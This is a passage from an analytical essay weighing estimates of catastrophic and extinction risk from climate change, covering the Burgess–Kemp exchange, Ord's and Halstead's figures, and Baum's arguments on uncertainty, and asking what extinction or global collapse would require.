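Two months later, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that catastrophes deserve study, but objected that researchers already give extreme futures too much attention. They found that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 made up about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent impacts reports. They also thought that SSP3-7.0, which Kemp's team had used to map future heat, assumed implausibly heavy coal use. They suggested SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario, with 2.1 to 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100 and damage of roughly 2 to 15 percent of world output.

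Burgess and colleagues also worry that talk of climate catastrophe could be misused. Exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisations and abortions in several countries. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, concerned about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to a farming and economic crisis. Burgess and colleagues suggest that talk of catastrophe may also be harming young people's mental health. In one international survey, 45 percent of young people said that thoughts about climate change were harming their daily lives.

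Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenarios is a poor measure of how much research exists on catastrophe. They are right, because a crop model run with RCP8.5 can show how maize grows in a hot climate but not what governments do when it fails. They added that temperatures could reach the levels in those scenarios with lower emissions if the climate responds strongly or people go on emitting for longer. A fragile world could also suffer a catastrophe at lower temperatures.

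Events since then have partly supported both sides. In 2026 scenario designers dropped the very high emissions that Burgess and colleagues had called implausible. But the new High scenario leads to about 3.3 degrees of warming in 2100 (range 2.6 to 4.4), more than the high end Burgess and colleagues had proposed.

Burgess and colleagues also argued that income per person would more than double in most countries by 2100 even in a pessimistic scenario. This is weak evidence against collapse, because the growth is an assumption of the scenario, which leaves out climate damage. The argument about misuse is better, but it is a reason to avoid exaggeration, not careful study.

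The reply includes a figure of 5 percent that readers could easily mistake for a forecast. Kemp and colleagues list five layers of risk: emissions, the climate's response, impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each had a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one went wrong would be:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

The 1 percent for each layer is an assumption. They point out that the layers aren't independent, but dependence can't raise the result above 5 percent. It could lower the result to as little as 1 percent if a single cause drove all five layers. High emissions hurt people only through the other layers, so they aren't a catastrophe in themselves.

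### Ord's 1 in 1,000

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked for a way climate change could directly destroy humanity's potential and found no convincing one. Sherwood and Huber's results suggest that even with 20 degrees of warming, some coasts and highlands would stay cool enough for people to survive. Ord called such a world "an unparalleled human and environmental tragedy" but could not see how any realistic heat stress would be an existential catastrophe (reported in Baum 2024, *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*).

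Ord still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. That is the same as his estimate for nuclear war and a hundredth of his estimate for artificial intelligence. The figure is his judgement of the rough size of the risk, not the result of a formula, and it allows for dangers he may have missed.

Baum argues that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is too strict because it requires an event to destroy humanity's potential in every possible future, so even a tiny chance of recovery disqualifies it. This is partly a disagreement about wording, since Ord does give climate change a probability above zero. But Baum is right that showing people could survive 20 degrees of warming doesn't show that they would. Even if some coast remained habitable, people might fight over it until few were left.

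### How Halstead reached a lower number

Halstead wrote his report to help people choose which global problems to work on. He estimated that current policies would most likely lead to 2.7 degrees of warming, with around a 5 percent chance of 4 degrees and well below a 1 percent chance of 6 degrees. Newer projections largely agree with these odds. In his worst case, people burn all the fossil fuel they can recover, about 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and warming most likely reaches 7 degrees, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5 degrees.

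He found no study of how much warming would end farming, so he made his own estimate. He took the monthly temperatures of ten cities in or near major farming regions and assumed that 40°C kills crops. He then estimated how much warming would push the hottest days past 40°C in more than eight months of the year, which would leave too little time for most staples to ripen. It would take about 9 degrees of global warming in Kochi in southern India, 10 in New Delhi, Málaga and Houston, 15 in Calgary, and 20 in Edinburgh and Moscow.

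These limits are too high, because plants stop producing much grain well before heat kills them. Halstead also leaves out drought and pests. But he doubts that the limits are wrong by more than 6 degrees, and even with an error that large, farming in Edinburgh and Moscow would not end until 14 degrees of warming.

He cites a projection that at 8 degrees of warming, people in the tropics could do only a fifth of the work they can do in safe conditions, if nobody moved away or used more cooling. At 6 degrees, New York would have worse heat stress than Bahrain has now. At about 11 degrees, the worst hours of the year would be lethal where most people now live, but even then he expects people to survive in cooler regions and in air-conditioned buildings.

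Halstead estimated the direct risk of extinction by multiplying the chance of reaching an extreme state by the chance that this state would trigger something deadly. In each case, he assumed that whatever it triggered would kill everyone.

| Route to extinction | Chance of reaching the extreme state | Chance that it leads to the deadly outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway warming | Burning all recoverable fuel: 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
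| More than about 10 degrees | Burning all recoverable fuel: 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| Loss of low clouds | Passing 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

Halstead took the 1 in 10 from a single researcher he consulted, though he thought it too high. He also doubts that 10 degrees would kill everyone. His results use these pessimistic assumptions and cover all future time, while Ord's estimate covers one century, so the gap between their estimates is even larger than the figures alone show.

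Halstead considers the indirect risk larger than the direct risk, mainly because of war between major powers. He thinks climate change could contribute little to a war between the United States and China or Russia, so his model includes only possible wars between India and Pakistan and between India and China. His pessimistic version assumes that climate change causes a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and that civil conflict causes a fifth of the risk of war between them. Climate change would then cause about 7 percent of the risk of that war. He also guesses how much such wars would add to the danger from new technologies, including engineered diseases. His best guess for the risk from this whole sequence of events is 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000.

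Later research supports Halstead's judgment on conflict but not on economic damage. He suspected that the leading estimates of how heat affects conflict were at least twice too high, and the same economists have since cut their estimate by more than half. For economic damage, he preferred models in which 4 degrees of warming reduces world output by about 5 percent, but newer statistical studies find much larger losses.

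### Whether the low estimates are too confident

The 1 in 500,000 chance that people burn all recoverable fuel is the weakest number in Halstead's calculation, and it comes from what he calls a back-of-the-envelope model. Burning it all would release three trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Emissions in the extension of the new High scenario are nearly as large. Nobody knows how likely emissions on that scale are, but odds of 1 in 500,000 would require more certainty than anyone can have about how people will get their energy in the 2200s.

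Any estimate this small also has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, fifty times the 1 in 5 million calculated for runaway warming. These inputs are invented, but more cautious ones lead to the same conclusion. A calculated risk of one in several million mostly shows that the known routes are unlikely, and the total risk depends on how far we trust the calculation.

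Halstead concedes that he doesn't know how to quantify this kind of error, but replies that it could go in either direction, since without human emissions the world might enter an ice age, which would also threaten civilisation. I don't find this convincing as an answer to how large the error could be, because the possibility that emissions prevent an ice age doesn't reduce the chance that they cause a different danger.

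Critics such as Steel and colleagues would also object that Halstead's model of indirect effects is too narrow. It leaves out a worldwide food crisis, a chain of failing banks and governments, and epidemics that spread because health services have broken down. Halstead argues that other dangers also have indirect effects, and that the most direct threats probably have the largest indirect effects. That is a fair answer for someone deciding which problem to work on, but it doesn't show that the indirect effects of climate change are any smaller.

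A simple example shows how sensitive such estimates are. Suppose warming raises the chance of a war between major powers this century by one percentage point, and 1 percent of such wars lead to extinction. Climate change then adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is between Ord's figure and Halstead's best guess. Nobody has measured either input, and changing both by a factor of three could make the result nine times larger or smaller. (That is why the argument between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 is unlikely to be settled soon.)

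### What it would take to kill everyone

Climate change could cause human extinction by itself only if every region, including Scotland, Patagonia, Siberia and the high Andes, became unable to support even a small population. People would also have to run out of other food, such as fish, livestock and stockpiles, and these conditions would have to persist until the last survivors died.

| What extinction requires | 4 degrees | 6 degrees | 8 degrees |
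|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal heat in every region | No | No | No, though it occurs every year in the most humid places |
| Failed farming in every region | No, harvests fall by an estimated 11–15% | No, estimated losses are about 20–50% | Very unlikely, since cool regions could still grow crops |
| No other food anywhere | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Conditions that last for generations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

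Warming easily meets the last condition, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. It doesn't come close to meeting the others at 4 degrees. At 6 degrees the range for harvests combines Hultgren and colleagues' straight line with the few modelling results that Halstead found. At 8 degrees the evidence is thin, but Halstead's estimates for Edinburgh and Moscow leave a wide margin even after a large correction.

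Extinction would also require a far greater loss of food than people tend to imagine. The world's crops contain about 12,500 trillion kilocalories a year, and a person needs roughly 840,000 a year. If 99 percent of the harvest were permanently lost, the rest could still feed nearly 150 million people, if they ate the crops directly. If 99.99 percent were lost, it could feed about 1.5 million. Billions of people would have died in either case, but humanity would not be extinct.

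Humans would go extinct only if every group on every continent died out. Survivors of a collapse might lack seeds, tools or the skill to farm in a new climate, and small groups can die out through disease or fighting. But people lived through the end of the last ice age with far simpler tools, while the climate and coastlines changed around them.

Extinction becomes more plausible if warming combines with a disaster that can reach people everywhere, such as an engineered disease or a nuclear war. Smoke from a large nuclear war could block sunlight and bring summer frost to farmland, with cool regions most at risk. The risk of extinction then depends mainly on how likely and how deadly the other disaster is. Warming adds to that risk if it makes the disaster more likely or recovery harder.

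### Why collapse needs much less

A state can fail while most of its people still have food. A state needs tax revenue, soldiers and police who follow orders, and enough trust that people obey the law when bread is expensive. Cool farmland in Scotland does not protect a government in a hot country whose people can't afford imported grain.

At 4 degrees, local collapses are a serious possibility in poor and divided countries. A worldwide collapse would also require richer states with milder climates to fail. The projected average losses in harvests and incomes don't seem large enough to cause that by themselves. It would take several bad harvests at once, followed by export bans, financial crises or war, and no one has a tested model of that sequence.

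At 6 degrees the margin gets much smaller. A loss of half, the upper end of Halstead's range, would cut the harvest from about 4,100 kilocalories per person per day to 2,050. That is close to what people need, so there would be enough for today's population only if almost none went to animals or fuel and everyone got an equal share, neither of which has ever happened.

Because 6 degrees would take a long time to reach, Halstead expects better farming to make up for such losses, provided society has not collapsed or stagnated for some other reason. That assumption is reasonable for estimating harvests, but it makes the result much less useful as evidence against collapse, because rising yields depend on working universities, fertiliser factories and trade.

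At 8 degrees, outdoor work would be nearly impossible in much of the tropics for part of the year, and many states there would probably not survive in their present form. Whether states in cooler regions survived would depend on how they dealt with hunger, migration and one another over several generations. "Broken world" seems to describe this better than "extinction". I can't find good grounds for calling global collapse either certain or so unlikely that it can be ignored.

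### What missing evidence can show

Few researchers have studied how warming of more than 5 degrees would affect people, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. Kemp and colleagues write that large uncertainties about dangerous surprises "are reasons to prioritize rather than neglect them". Baum goes further, arguing that greater uncertainty generally makes a global catastrophe more likely.

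To illustrate Baum's reasoning, suppose the best guess is that warming kills 2 percent of humanity, a catastrophe means more than 25 percent die, and the possible errors follow a bell curve. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 5 percentage points, the chance of passing 25 percent is about 1 in 500,000. If it is 15 points, the chance is about 6 percent, even though the best guess is the same, because the wider curve extends much further past the threshold.

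The mathematics is right, but someone has to choose the width of the curve. Baum acknowledges that the extra uncertainty could be mostly about milder outcomes, in which case a catastrophe becomes no more likely. He also suggests treating something as a global catastrophic risk until researchers can show that it can't pass the threshold, or would do so only in trivially rare cases. That rule is sensible for deciding what to study but a poor way to estimate a probability, since it can make a danger look large just because nobody has studied it.

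Missing evidence should make us less sure of any estimate for 6 or 8 degrees, including the low ones, but it isn't evidence that the harm would be great. It adds more uncertainty to estimates of collapse than to estimates of extinction, because the survival of farming in cool regions puts some limit on the harm, and there is no similar reason to expect states and trade to survive.

Kemp and colleagues also mention a rule called minimax, under which governments choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule can be applied without probabilities, but it can lead to strange choices. They note that reflective particles might make the likely outcome better and the worst outcome worse than warming alone. A government following minimax would then reject the particles, however unlikely that worst outcome was. It would still need some idea of the odds to decide whether rejecting them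 was wise.

People who think the risk of extinction is low often say that nobody knows of a mechanism by which warming would cause it. The strength of this argument depends on how likely researchers were to find a mechanism if one existed. Suppose that before anyone looked, there was a 1 in 100 chance that one existed. If researchers had an 80 percent chance of finding a real mechanism, finding none lowers the chance that one exists to about 1 in 500. If they had a 20 percent chance of finding it, the chance that one exists falls only to about 1 in 125.

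Scientists have searched fairly well for direct physical mechanisms by which warming could cause human extinction. They understand how the body loses heat, can calculate what a runaway greenhouse would require, and have evidence from much hotter periods in the past, so it is reassuring that they have found no such mechanism. They have barely begun to study chains of political and economic failure, and physical laws can't rule out the ways people might react to a crisis. Few experts would have predicted the course of the 2008 financial crisis, although all the banks and contracts involved already existed.

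Kemp and colleagues propose a way to search for such chains. Researchers would apply a standard set of disasters to existing models of trade, finance and food supply, then see where shortages appear and which governments might respond by banning exports. The first results would be crude. But if many such tests at 4 degrees produced no global collapse, that would be a better reason to think one unlikely than the fact that nobody has yet described how it would happen.
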